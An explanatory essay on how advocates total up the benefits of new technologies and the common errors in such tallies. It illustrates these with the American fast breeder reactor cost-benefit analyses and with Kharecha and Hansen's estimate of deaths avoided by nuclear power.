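# How advocates add up the benefits of new technologies, and where the totals go wrong

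## How a benefit tally is made

A benefit tally is the sum of several estimated gains from one technology. The unit may be dollars a year, lives saved, tonnes of carbon dioxide or hours of free time. Companies, consultancies, trade bodies, ministries and academics all produce these totals, often before the technology has spread far, because investors and legislators want to know whether it deserves funding, and a long list of separate effects is hard to act on. The public mostly sees only the headline figure, without the years it covers, the assumed uptake, or whether costs were subtracted.

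The arithmetic comes largely from cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use to judge whether a road or a regulation is worth having. American agencies use *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992), published by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB replaced these guidelines in 2023, then reinstated them in April 2025 through a memorandum, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). British departments use the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026). A company that publishes a forecast for its own product does not have to follow either guide.

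### The recipe

Take an imaginary gadget that warns bakers when bread is about to burn. An advocate who wants to put a yearly value on it needs five numbers:

- Size of the activity: the country's bakeries bake 10 billion loaves a year.
- Share the technology affects: 40% of loaves come from ovens that the gadget fits.
- Adoption rate: half of those ovens have one by year ten.
- Improvement: burnt loaves fall from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100.
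- Money value: each loaf that does not burn saves $2 of flour, fuel and labour.

Multiplying gives 10 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $2, or $80 million in year ten. The advocate then repeats the sum for other categories (less gas, fewer kitchen fires, shorter shifts) and for other years, and adds everything together:

Total = sum over all categories and years of (size × share affected × adoption rate × improvement × money value)

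The recipe multiplies five inputs, so modest errors in the same direction compound. If each input is 25% too high, the product is about three times the true value, and if each is 20% too low, the product is about a third of it.

The adoption rate is the easiest input to leave out. Without it, the total doubles to $160 million, which is what the gadget would save if every suitable oven had one. That figure is legitimate to calculate, and headline writers often mark it with "potential" or "up to", but it is not a forecast.

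The total also depends on how quickly adoption grows. If it climbs by five percentage points a year, the gain rises from $8 million in year one to $80 million in year ten, and the ten-year sum is $440 million. Multiplying the year-ten figure by ten would give $800 million, but that assumes half the ovens had the gadget from the first day.

Money that arrives later is also worth less than money today, so analysts convert future sums to present value by dividing a gain in year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is a yearly discount rate. In the UK government's worked example, a benefit of £1,000 in year five has a present value of £842 at 3.5%. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much weight to give the future, and governments disagree. The February 2026 Green Book uses 3.5% for the first thirty years, lower rates after that, and a separate 1.5% rate for effects on life and health. OMB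 asks for 7% as the base case for public investments. At 3.5%, the gadget's ten-year total of $440 million falls to about $347 million, and at 7% to about $278 million.

The choice of discount rate matters more the further away a gain is. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB's 2023 guide for regulations set a default rate of 2%. That guide was reversed in February 2025, according to the White House list of memoranda. A gain of $1,000 thirty years away is worth about $552 today at 2%, $356 at 3.5% and $131 at 7%. A tally whose gains lie mostly in the distant future can therefore quadruple or shrink to a quarter when the rate changes, even if expectations of the technology stay the same.

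### From gross to net

The $80 million is a gross benefit, which counts only the gains. Net benefit is the gains minus all costs and harms, and calculating it from the gross figure takes several corrections.

The baseline is what would have happened without the technology. Suppose bakeries were replacing old ovens anyway, and the new ovens would have cut burning from 5 loaves in 100 to 4 by year ten. The gadget then saves one loaf in 100 rather than two, and the gain halves to $40 million. The correction can also raise the gain. If ageing ovens would instead have increased burning to 6 loaves in 100, the gadget saves three loaves in 100 and the gain is $120 million. An advocate who uses today as the baseline is forecasting that nothing else will change.

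An offset is a cost, harm or change in behaviour that cancels part of a gain. Bakers who trust the alarm may watch the oven less and burn $8 million worth of bread that they would otherwise have saved. The gadget might also cost $12 million a year to buy and maintain. Subtracting both from the $40 million baseline-corrected gain leaves a net benefit of $20 million, a quarter of the advocate's original figure.

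Whether a change in behaviour is a loss depends on what the tally counts. The UK government tells its analysts to allow for the rebound effect, in which people spend part of the money they save through energy efficiency on using more energy. That extra use counts entirely as a loss in a tally of carbon emissions but partly as a gain in a tally of human welfare, since people presumably got something they wanted, such as a warmer house.

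A transfer moves money from one party to another without making society richer. Suppose competition forces the bakeries to pass on $15 million of their $40 million saving as cheaper bread. Households are then $15 million better off, and the bakeries keep $25 million. An advocate who adds "bakeries save $40 million" to "households save $15 million" counts the price cut twice. The mistake is hard to spot because each figure is correct on its own.

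Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. A shopper who would have paid $4 for a loaf and pays $3 has a surplus of $1. OMB treats consumer surplus as the best measure of the total benefit to society wherever analysts can work it out, and leaving it out makes a tally too small. A product that people receive free adds nothing to sales, however much they value it. But adding consumer surplus to revenue overstates the net benefit, because it doesn't subtract the cost of production. If the loaf costs $2 to make, the net benefit is $2, of which the shopper keeps $1 and the baker $1. Adding the $3 price to the $1 surplus gives $4, which is the gross value.

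### Overlapping gains

Now suppose three separate measures each promise to cut the same cost, by 30%, 20% and 10%. The tempting total is 60%. Start instead with a bill of $100. The 30% cut leaves $70. The 20% cut acts on that $70 and leaves $56. The 10% cut acts on the $56 and leaves $50.40. The three together save 49.6%. The order makes no difference to the total, and the general formula for measures that each act on what the others leave is:

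Combined saving = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

where each s is one measure's saving as a fraction. For small cuts the correction hardly matters, since two cuts of 2% save 3.96% rather than 4%. With many cuts it becomes large. Twelve measures of 10% each would add up to an impossible 120%, while the formula gives about 72%.

The order does affect how much credit each measure gets. The 10% measure saves $10 if it comes first and $5.60 if it comes last. Each promoter measures his own product against the original bill, as if it came first, so adding up the promoters' figures gives $60, which is too high. Crediting each measure only with what it adds after the other two gives $39.80, which is too low. The total savings have to come from one calculation that includes all three measures.

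The formula assumes that the measures interact in a certain way, which is not always true. If three measures cut a bill by 30%, 20% and 10%, and each saves on a separate item such as fuel, labour or waste, the savings add up to 60%. If all three cut the same waste, the combined saving may be no more than the largest, 30%. Some measures are worth more together than apart. The UK government gives the example of a railway extension made up of track, stations and signals, where it sees no sense in asking what share of the railway's value belongs to the signals. An advocate who valued each part separately could easily get too low a total.

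Lives follow the same logic as costs. Two safety measures that would each have prevented the same death prevent one death between them.

Double counting also happens along a chain of cause and effect, when advocates count one gain twice under different names. A writer in Prospect, a British magazine, gives the standard example of a new road whose promoters claim both the faster journeys and the rise in land values at the far end. Land there costs more because people can reach it faster, so a promoter may claim only one of the two gains. In the bakery, an advocate makes the same mistake by entering a saved loaf once as flour not wasted and again as an extra loaf to sell. The baker can bake one loaf fewer or sell one more, but not both.

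### Gains that depend on the same thing

Overlap between gains affects how much they are worth if they arrive. Whether they will arrive is a separate question, and many people's intuitions about it are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic.

Suppose a technology offers ten possible gains of $100 billion each, and each has a 20% chance of happening. The expected value of each gain is 20% of $100 billion, or $20 billion, so the expected total is $200 billion. This holds even if the gains are linked so that either all ten happen or none do, as long as they do not overlap.

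The links between the gains greatly change the range of outcomes. If the ten gains are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. There is a 77% chance that between one and three succeed, which puts the total between $100 billion and $300 billion. If instead all ten depend on one shared condition, such as a single component that must work, there is an 80% chance that the total is zero and a 20% chance that it is $1 trillion.

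Real cases will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose all ten gains need the same permit, regulators have a 40% chance of granting it, and each gain has a 50% chance of happening if they do. Each gain still has a 20% chance overall.

| How the ten gains relate | Expected total | Chance of nothing | Chance of the full $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $200 billion | 11% | about 1 in 10 million |
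| One permit, then separate even chances | $200 billion | 60% | about 1 in 2,600 |
| All depend on one condition | $200 billion | 80% | 1 in 5 |

A headline figure of $1 trillion for this technology would be the sum of all gains at full value, or the total if everything succeeds. That is five times the expected total in every row of the table. As a prediction, it is least implausible where the gains are most tightly linked.

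So a shared condition does not by itself make an expected total wrong, but it makes it very easy to leave out the probability that the condition is met. Specialists who each study one gain will tend to take the permit for granted, since without it they would have nothing to study, and each will report an even chance. Adding ten even chances of $100 billion gives $500 billion, but the permit has only a 40% chance of being granted, so the right figure is $200 billion. Because no particular specialist is responsible for including that 40%, a tally with many contributors can omit it without anyone making an error in their own field.

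Links between benefits don't change the expected total unless the benefits overlap. For example, if two measures would each halve the same bill and each has an even chance of working, the expected saving is 43.75% if they are independent but 37.5% if they work or fail together. The saving is lower in the second case because whenever one measure works, the other does too, and the second has only half the bill left to cut.

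The spread of possible outcomes often matters even when the expected total is the same. Someone who must pay $150 billion up front faces very different bets in the top and bottom rows. OMB gives the example of a cautious person who values a 50-50 chance of $100 or nothing at only $45. It also tells agencies that the size of the swings can matter much less than whether they rise and fall with things like national income. A gain that comes only when everyone is already prosperous helps less than one that comes in a slump.

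### The rules analysts already have

None of these errors is new to the people who write official guidance, and both governments have rules that would catch most of them.

OMB tells agencies to count only the gains that would not have happened without a programme, or else to count the activity it displaces as a cost. The UK government calls outcomes that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and the rest "additionality". It warns that exaggerating the costs of carrying on as before makes a proposal look better than it is. It also says that carrying on as before does not mean doing nothing, since people and firms will pursue their aims in other ways.

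OMB excludes transfers from net present value and asks agencies to discuss separately who gains and who loses. The UK government allows analysts to leave transfers out or to enter them as both a benefit and a cost, so that they cancel. The second option changes the benefit-cost ratio. A project with benefits of 30 and costs of 10 has a net benefit of 20 and a ratio of 3. Adding a transfer of 10 to both sides leaves the net benefit at 20 but lowers the ratio to 2.

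Both governments also refuse to count multiplier effects, the further rounds of spending that follow when a project's workers spend their wages. Almost any spending produces these effects, so they aren't a reason to choose one project over another. In the UK, analysts must normally assume that every worker a project hires leaves a job somewhere else. To claim otherwise, they need compelling evidence and the signature of the department's chief economist.

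To handle uncertainty, both guides endorse expected values, in which the analyst multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The UK government also requires an explicit cut for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to overstate benefits and understate costs. The size of the cut should be based on past results. If a department's past projects delivered on average 70% of their forecast benefits, its next forecast should be cut by 30%.

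These rules have limits when applied to a whole technology. They were written for comparing ways to spend a budget, and the UK government tells analysts to leave changes in GDP out of such comparisons, on the grounds that most proposals are too small to move the economy. Advocates of a new technology usually claim that it will move the economy. Assuming that every new hire leaves another job is sensible for a bypass, but less obviously right for a technology that might change how much people want to work or how many workers employers need. The rules also rely on someone checking the work, and publishers of brochures mostly don't face the checks that government departments do.

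The UK government asks for switching values, which show how far an assumption must move before the conclusion changes. The same test is easy to apply to any tally. The bread gadget's $40 million gain came from saving one loaf in 100, and the offsets came to $20 million. If the offsets stay the same, the gadget stops being worthwhile once it saves fewer than one loaf in 200.

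## The fast breeder reactor: benefits that all depended on the same forecasts

A breeder reactor is a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that keeps an ordinary reactor running. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium, another reactor fuel, when it absorbs a neutron. Light-water reactors, the standard American type, use less than 1% of the energy in natural uranium. A breeder can use far more of that energy because it turns so much uranium-238 into plutonium.

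The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that ran the American nuclear programme, wanted breeders because it expected cheap uranium to run out. Sokolski (1982), in *The Clinch River Folly*, recounts that as early as 1944, scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, estimated that the world's uranium-235 would cover American electricity needs for only a year and a half. Prospectors found far more in the 1950s, but in the 1960s utilities ordered so many light-water reactors that the AEC again foresaw a shortage. It had told the President in a 1962 report that economic breeders were "essential to long-range major use of nuclear energy" and that the government must take the lead in developing them. In 1967 it gave top priority among civilian reactors to one design, the liquid metal fast breeder, which is cooled by molten sodium instead of water.

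### One calculation, run twice

The programme's first full benefit tally was the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1969). The staff used a linear programming model to find the cheapest way to meet their forecast of American electricity demand from 1970 to 2020, given fuel prices and the cost of building and running each type of power station. Their baseline contained fossil-fuel plants, light-water reactors and a more fuel-efficient design, the high-temperature gas reactor. They then added breeders from 1984 and ran the model again. The gross benefit was the drop in the cost of fifty years of electricity.

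The staff worked through 36 cases and picked out one as the most probable. In it uranium becomes dearer, fossil fuel prices stay level and electricity demand grows by an average of 6.3% a year. The results were:

- Gross benefit, undiscounted: $207 billion
- Gross benefit, present value at 7%: $9.1 billion
- Government research cost, present value: $2.5 billion
- Net benefit: $6.6 billion
- Benefit-cost ratio: 3.6

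Most of the undiscounted $207 billion benefit arrives late in the fifty years, while the research costs, about $4 billion undiscounted, come early. Discounting at 7% therefore divides the benefit by 23 and the cost by only 1.6.

The method has strengths. The staff did not add up separate estimates for fuel, enrichment and construction, so they could not easily count an overlap twice. Their baseline also included a serious competitor, the gas reactor, which an advocate who wanted the largest possible total would have left out. When they repeated the exercise three years later, they tested a case in which the gas reactor never reached the market, and the breeder's benefit rose from $21.5 billion to $42.3 billion.

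The net figure is incomplete because the AEC subtracted only the government's future research spending. It was right to leave out money already spent, which no decision could recover, but it should have subtracted what manufacturers and utilities would spend on development. Those sums were small, as the two groups together were investing about $26 million a year in the late 1960s. Stopping the count in 2020 made the total too small, because many of the breeders in the staff's model would still have had up to thirty years of useful life.

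### The same saving under several names

Besides cheaper electricity, the AEC listed what it called other tangible benefits. The country would need 1,450 kilotons less uranium oxide over the fifty years, and less capacity for enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in reactor fuel. Breeders would also produce large amounts of plutonium, use up the stockpile of depleted uranium and give the owners of light-water reactors a premium market for their plutonium.

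Most of these are reasons why the electricity is cheaper. A utility that buys less uranium has a smaller fuel bill, and the model already compares fuel bills, so adding a separate value for the uranium saved would count it twice. In the AEC's results, moving from a constant uranium price of $8 a pound to a rising one adds $10.3 billion to the cost of electricity without breeders, but only $3.5 billion with them. The rising price therefore accounts for $6.8 billion, or three-quarters, of the breeder's $9.1 billion benefit in the most probable case. If uranium had stayed at $8, the benefit would have been about $2.3 billion, slightly less than the research cost.

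The premium market for plutonium is a transfer. Owners of light-water reactors would gain what owners of breeders paid.

The AEC left the listed items out of its benefit-cost ratio, so the ratio does not count any of them twice. But the summary describes the breeder as offering large money benefits from cheap electricity and "also other tangible quantitative benefits", which encourages readers to add the two together. The list also mixes benefits already counted in the electricity savings with others missing from the sum. Cleaner air was missing because the price of coal-fired electricity did not include the harm done by smoke.

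### What the discount rate did

The AEC's 7% was roughly what private utilities paid for capital in 1967. They raised 52% of their money from bonds at 4.23% and 48% from shareholders who earned 10%, which averages out at 7%. By 1969 interest rates had risen, and the staff calculated that the same method gave 7.92%. They kept 7% to avoid delaying the study.

At a discount rate of 5%, the planned programme had a net benefit of $19.2 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of 7.8, but at 12.5% the ratio was only 0.2. Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's reactor division, warned in the preface that rates above 8 or 9% would reduce the benefits significantly. Within a few years the Office of Management and Budget was pressing for 10%, and the AEC's 1974 analysis included results at that rate.

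Donald Rice, president of the research organisation RAND, reviewed the 1974 analysis at the government's request. He favoured a discount rate near 10%, but thought that electricity demand, construction costs and uranium supply mattered more to the decision.

### A larger total, tested one change at a time

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Updated (1970) Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1972) raised the estimated gross benefit from $9.1 billion to $21.5 billion and the benefit-cost ratio from 3.6 to 9.0. The staff added $6.7 billion for higher forecasts of electricity demand, $1.2 billion for more expensive enrichment, and a combined $7.1 billion for higher fossil fuel and construction costs and a correction that counted the full life of each plant. They subtracted $2.6 billion for a two-year delay in the breeder's introduction, to 1986.

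The staff then changed the inputs to see how far the benefit moved:

| Change to the base case | Gross benefit at 7% | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.5 billion | 9.0 |
| More uranium discovered | $20.1 billion | 8.4 |
| Electricity demand about 20% lower | $14.8 billion | 6.2 |
| Breeder plants cost 10% more | $10.9 billion | 4.5 |
| Unlimited uranium at $8 a pound | $1.2 billion | 0.5 |

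A 10 percent increase in the price of a breeder plant halves the benefit, because breeders cost more to build but less to fuel, and the benefit is a small difference between two large sums. The AEC said that pollution controls on coal plants might more than make up for such an increase. That was a fair point about coal, but it didn't strengthen the case for breeders over light-water reactors.

The estimated benefit hardly changed when the staff assumed new uranium discoveries, partly because they kept demand at its high forecast. At that level of demand, the country would still use up its cheap ore and have to turn to expensive ore. None of their 16 cases combined two changes unfavorable to the breeder, such as more uranium and lower demand.

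But the inputs are connected. If reactors are expensive to build, electricity costs more and people use less of it. Utilities then build fewer reactors and buy less uranium, so uranium stays cheap. The AEC's model could not include these effects because it kept demand fixed whatever the price. Every gain in the tally depended on high demand and scarce uranium, and those two conditions were likely to fail together.

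In a June 1975 letter, which Cochran (1975) attached to his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Dr. Thomas B. Cochran*, Rice expected several circumstances adverse to the breeder to occur "in concert". The AEC's 1974 analysis had put the present value of the research cost at $5 billion. Rice found that, at a 10% discount rate, gross benefits were below that figure in 15 of the analysis's 61 breeder cases. They were below it in 11 of the 16 cases in which breeders stayed $100 per kilowatt more expensive than light-water reactors, and in seven of the eight that also had lower demand. These counts are not probabilities, since the AEC chose which cases to run, but they show how quickly the net benefit disappears when two assumptions fail at once.

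### The critics' case and the government's reply

By 1975 the breeder was the largest item in the federal energy budget, at $450 million for the coming year, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Fast breeder reactor program* hearings. The programme's most persistent critic was Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council. He argued that the AEC had chosen a value favourable to the breeder for almost every input.

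Rice's easiest target was the cost of research. The estimate for the whole programme had reached $10.7 billion, more than double the figure of two years earlier and triple that of 1967 after adjusting for inflation. The cost of the main test reactor had risen from $87 million to over $1 billion, and that of the first demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, from $700 million to over $1.7 billion before construction began. Rice thought the final research bill might be two or three times the AEC's estimate, because that had happened in military projects that pushed technology as far.

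Cochran and Rice also disputed the AEC's estimates of reactor costs. In its 1974 analysis, the AEC assumed that an early commercial breeder would cost $520 per kilowatt, against $420 for a light-water reactor, and that the gap would close within 13 years as manufacturers gained experience. It assumed no such savings for light-water reactors. Cochran replied that the price of light-water reactors had been rising even after adjusting for inflation, and that if experience did lower costs, it would do so first for light-water reactors, which would widen the gap.

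Rice started instead from the estimated costs of planned reactors, which were more than $3,400 per kilowatt for Clinch River and about $2,000 for the larger plant meant to follow it. He assumed that each doubling of the number built would cut the cost of the next reactor by 10%. Starting from $2,000, the cost falls to $680 after nearly 1,200 reactors, which is still well above $420. Clinch River was a small plant, and small plants cost more per kilowatt, so the $2,000 figure is the fairer starting point, though it rested on a rough estimate.

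Cochran called the AEC's forecast of electricity demand staggering. The agency expected Americans to use 27.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2020, about fifteen times as much as in the mid-1970s. He expected half that or less. For uranium, he preferred an estimate by the utilities' own research institute that was much higher than the AEC's.

By then the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) had taken over the AEC's reactor work, and in 1975 its staff answered the Natural Resources Defense Council with a new analysis. By Cochran's account, they cut forecast nuclear capacity in 2000 from 1,200 gigawatts to 900. They also raised their uranium prices, because the earlier analysis had confused the cost of mining uranium with its selling price. Cochran accepted that correction but said they had applied it to the wrong supply estimate. They kept the learning assumption. Rice quotes them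 as calling the breeder "a well-advanced technology", and they defended learning by pointing to light-water reactors, whose costs they said had fallen by about 10% with each doubling. This defence was awkward because the AEC's calculation assumed no further learning for light-water reactors.

Weeks later ERDA sent Congress an energy plan. Even the scenario that assumed every technology would be developed had only half of the 900 gigawatts. Two of the plan's scenarios had 80 gigawatts of breeders in 2000 and three had none. The AEC's best estimate six months earlier had been 400 gigawatts.

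The two sides also disagreed about delaying the breeder. The AEC found that each year of delay cut the present value of the gross benefit by between $1.3 billion and $2 billion, and it expected a slower research programme to cost more in total. Cochran cited a 1975 review of the rival studies, written by Mark Sharefkin of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Sharefkin pointed out that an analysis which only compares having breeders with not having them will always favour the earliest date. James Plummer and Richard Richels compared different start dates directly, assuming lower demand and constant research costs, and Rice read their results as showing little difference between 1988 and 2006. Waiting saves interest on the research money and gives time to learn how much uranium there is.

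Alan Manne, a Harvard economist, compared the breeder with a cheaper alternative, which was to charge more for electricity at busy times so that utilities would need fewer power stations. In his example, this was worth about ten times as much as having the breeder early. The AEC's baseline included other reactors but no way of using less electricity.

Cochran's own tally has the same flaw as the previous section's example of three measures that cut the same bill. He wanted to show that the country could meet demand in 2020 without breeders. He credited solar power with 20% of the AEC's forecast, fusion with 8%, geothermal energy with 6% and organic waste with 2%, which makes 36%. He then added 50% for lower demand to get 86%. But most of the figures for the new sources were estimates of shares of total electricity, and if demand halves, a 20% share is half as much electricity. If the new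 sources supply 36% of the smaller total, the combined figure is 1 − 0.5 × 0.64, or 68%. Other sources, mainly fossil fuels, would then have to supply 8.8 trillion kilowatt-hours, not the 3.8 trillion he allowed for. His sum is right only if the new sources could produce the same amount of electricity whatever the demand.

Cochran acknowledged that every cost-benefit study of the breeder, including his own group's, depended critically on the same five inputs: the discount rate, the cost of research, the extra cost of building a breeder, electricity demand and uranium supply. He also acknowledged that anyone could change these inputs to get widely varying results. He told Congress that it should still consider the economics, because the basic arguments for the programme were economic, and that it should work out whose assumptions were reasonable.

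The risk of spreading nuclear weapons was hard to express in money. A commercial breeder would contain about three tons of plutonium, enough for several hundred weapons. In 1977 President Carter ordered a review of the programme, and four members of the review's steering committee dissented. In their report, *Proliferation Resistant Nuclear Power Technologies*, Cochran, Train and colleagues (1977) argued that this risk had to take precedence over any economic benefit. Most of the other members, who came largely from utilities, national laboratories and the nuclear industry, saw no fatal flaw in the programme and wanted to continue it to avoid a uranium crisis at the end of the century.

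### How likely did success have to be?

The AEC's staff stated openly that the analysis assumed a successful research programme followed by a competitive industry. The most basic condition the benefits shared was that the breeder would work. If it failed, cheaper power, uranium savings and reduced enrichment would all disappear. The ratio of 3.6 does not account for that possibility.

The missing step is short. Let p be the chance that the programme succeeds, and suppose that the research money is gone either way and that failure brings no benefit. The programme breaks even when

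p × $9.1 billion = $2.5 billion

which gives p = 27%. The break-even chance is always the research cost divided by the gross benefit, so it can be worked out for any case:

| Case | Gross benefit | Research cost | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, most probable | $9.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 27% |
| 1969, breeder two years late | $7.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 35% |
| 1969, research cost triples | $9.1 billion | $7.5 billion | 82% |
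| 1969, uranium stays at $8 | $2.3 billion | $2.5 billion | none is high enough |
| 1972, base case | $21.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 11% |
| 1972, plants cost 10% more | $10.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 22% |

The programme needed about a 27% chance of success to break even, which a supporter in 1969 could reasonably have found encouraging. But to earn the $9.1 billion, engineers had to make the breeder work, manufacturers had to sell it at close to the planned price, electricity demand had to keep growing rapidly and uranium had to become scarce. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit needed all four conditions, that they were independent and that each had a 72% chance. All four would then hold 27% of the time. Someone who was fairly confident about each condition would therefore have judged the programme roughly break-even, while the published ratio was $3.60 of benefit for every dollar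 spent.

Demand and uranium prices were not independent, which partly helps the case for the breeder. When conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than 27%, so the expected benefit is higher. But the chance that most of them fail at once is also higher.

The calculation also assumes that the government had to commit the whole $2.5 billion at the start. If the first $1 billion had been enough to show whether the breeder would succeed, the government could have stopped there if it was going to fail. The expected cost would then be $1 billion plus p × $1.5 billion, and the break-even chance falls to about 13%. Rice's advice followed this logic. He wanted small steps, cheap prototypes and time to test each one, and he thought this route would deliver a breeder only a few years late if the AEC's forecasts turned out to be right. The 13% argument justifies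 research but not an early commitment to commercial plants, so supporters could not use it to justify Clinch River.

### What happened

The forecasts failed together, and one chain of events explains much of the failure. According to Sokolski, electricity prices rose in the mid-1970s, demand grew much more slowly, and many utilities cancelled reactors they had ordered. Uranium prices also rose, which seemed for a while to prove the AEC right. But the higher price led prospectors to find large deposits of cheap ore in Canada and Australia, while known American reserves doubled. By 1982 American uranium mines were closing for lack of customers.

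Official forecasts of American nuclear capacity in the year 2000 kept shrinking:

| Year of forecast | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,200 gigawatts | Cochran |
| 1975, staff analysis | 900 gigawatts | Cochran |
| 1975, energy plan | about 450 gigawatts | Cochran |
| 1977 | 350 gigawatts | Cochran and colleagues |
| 1982, low estimate | 105 gigawatts | Sokolski |

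The actual figure was just under 100 gigawatts. Even the dissenters of 1977, who thought 350 gigawatts was too high to be credible, had set their upper limit at 250.

American power stations generated about 3.8 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2000 and about 4 trillion in 2020. The AEC's 1969 base forecast for those years was 8 trillion and 18.5 trillion, and its lowest forecast, meant as the pessimistic case, was about 5 trillion and 11 trillion. Cochran's forecast for 2020, up to 13.8 trillion, was also too high. His alternatives did worse than his demand forecast, since fusion supplied no electricity in 2020 and solar power supplied about 3%. He was right that the country could manage without the breeder, but nearly all of the reason was that demand was about 85% below the AEC's 1974 forecast.

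Uranium turned out even cheaper than the critics expected. In 1972 the AEC thought that without breeders the country would be using uranium at $50 a pound by 2020. American reactor operators paid about $33 in 2020, or roughly $5 in 1970 money. That is less than the $8 the AEC assumed in its case with unlimited cheap uranium, an outer limit it did not consider realistic. In that case the breeder repaid half its research cost, and the AEC was still assuming far more demand than there was.

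The reactors also became more expensive. By 1982 France had the most advanced breeder programme, and Sokolski reports that the French put the cost of their breeder at 2.28 times that of a comparable light-water reactor. They hoped to reduce this to 1.68 times with a mature design. The AEC had found in 1972 that a 10% premium was enough to halve the benefit. Even the most favourable study Sokolski cites found that uranium would have to reach $188 a pound in 1982 money, more than ten times the price at the time, before a commercial breeder could compete.

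Clinch River took years to cancel. The AEC had estimated its cost at $400 million in 1971. By late 1981 the Department of Energy's estimate was about $3.6 billion in 1982 dollars, roughly four times as much after inflation. Private industry had promised $257 million and had contributed $122 million, half of it in services. Sokolski, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the true cost at $8 billion to $11 billion, including about $4 billion of interest on government borrowing. That is a reasonable estimate of the burden on the budget, but it isn't comparable with the AEC's discounted benefits, because discounting already accounts for the time the money is tied up.

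Supporters also had an argument that did not rest on the forecasts. Government auditors wrote in *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* (1980) that the country needed to build and run a demonstration breeder if it wanted to keep nuclear power even as a long-term option. Cochran had already rejected this as insurance against a risk that did not exist, and he favoured continued laboratory research and work on other energy sources as cheaper insurance. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River*, advocates of the Clinch River plant leaned more on other arguments as the economic case weakened. One was that the United States would have no breeder without the plant, which the foundation called untrue because a separate research programme did not depend on it. A motion to end the funding failed by one vote in September 1982, and Congress stopped paying for the plant in 1983.

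The AEC added up the breeder's benefits carefully but relied on bad forecasts. It used a fair baseline, avoided double counting in the ratio, and made some choices that understated the benefit. Its staff also published sensitivity results showing how the benefit could vanish. The total was still unreliable because nearly all of the benefit depended on uranium being scarce and demand soaring, and the AEC did not estimate how likely either was.

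The United States still has no commercial breeder. Russia has gone furthest, and in 2025 it was running two sodium-cooled fast reactors at Beloyarsk. China started building two of about 600 megawatts each, one in 2017 and the other in 2020. India had spent more than two decades on a 500-megawatt breeder and was still preparing to start it up in 2025. TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, but it will run on enriched uranium and is not meant to breed.

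## Deaths avoided by nuclear power: a total that depends on the baseline

The case for the breeder reactor was a forecast of money saved, while the best-known tally for the reactors that utilities went on to build counts lives already saved. Power stations that burn coal, oil or gas give off fine particles and gases that cause fatal heart and lung disease, and reactors give off almost none. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen, both climate scientists at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, along with 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions.

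### How they reached 1.84 million

For each country and year, Kharecha and Hansen asked how many people would have died if fossil fuels had generated the electricity that came from reactors. In simplified form:

Deaths avoided = nuclear electricity × (coal share × coal death rate + gas share × gas death rate − nuclear death rate)

They took the death rates from a 2007 study of European power generation. The rates cover accidents and pollution from the mine to the waste dump, per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours):

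- Coal: 28.67 deaths, with a range from 7.15 to 114
- Natural gas: 2.82 deaths, with a range from 0.7 to 11.2
- Nuclear: 0.074 deaths

The shares come from a rule of thumb based on capacity factor, which is a reactor's actual output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor with a capacity factor above 65%, because coal plants also run more or less constantly, and that gas would have replaced the rest. Worldwide, this works out to about 95% coal and 5% gas.

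"Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power" attributes 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself. At 0.074 deaths per TWh, that implies about 66,000 TWh of electricity. Multiplying this by 27.3, the net deaths avoided per TWh if the alternative was 95% coal and 5% gas, reproduces the paper's total of about 1.8 million.

The figure subtracts the deaths nuclear power caused, which many tallies do not. Kharecha and Hansen left out deaths from climate change and non-fatal illness, both of which would have increased the estimated benefit. They put cases of non-fatal illness at roughly ten times the number of deaths for fossil fuels and three times for nuclear. They also left out any deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons, which would have reduced the benefit, because they saw no meaningful way to estimate them.

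### Changing the replacement

The baseline here is a world with no reactors, and the 95/5 mix is a guess about how that world would have made its electricity. The table keeps the death rates and the 66,000 TWh fixed and changes only the mix. It gives renewables the same death rate as nuclear, because Kharecha and Hansen describe the two as broadly similar, and it counts no deaths for electricity that nobody uses.

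| What replaces the reactors | Deaths avoided per TWh | Total, 1971–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| All coal | 28.6 | 1.89 million |
| 95% coal, 5% gas | 27.3 | 1.80 million |
| Half coal, half gas | 15.7 | 1.03 million |
| 40% coal, 30% gas, 15% renewables, 15% lower demand | 12.3 | 0.81 million |
| All gas | 2.7 | 0.18 million |
| All renewables | about 0 | about 0 |

In the mixed case, coal supplies 40% of the electricity that replaces nuclear power and causes 93% of the deaths, so the total is close to 1.9 million multiplied by coal's assumed share of the replacement.

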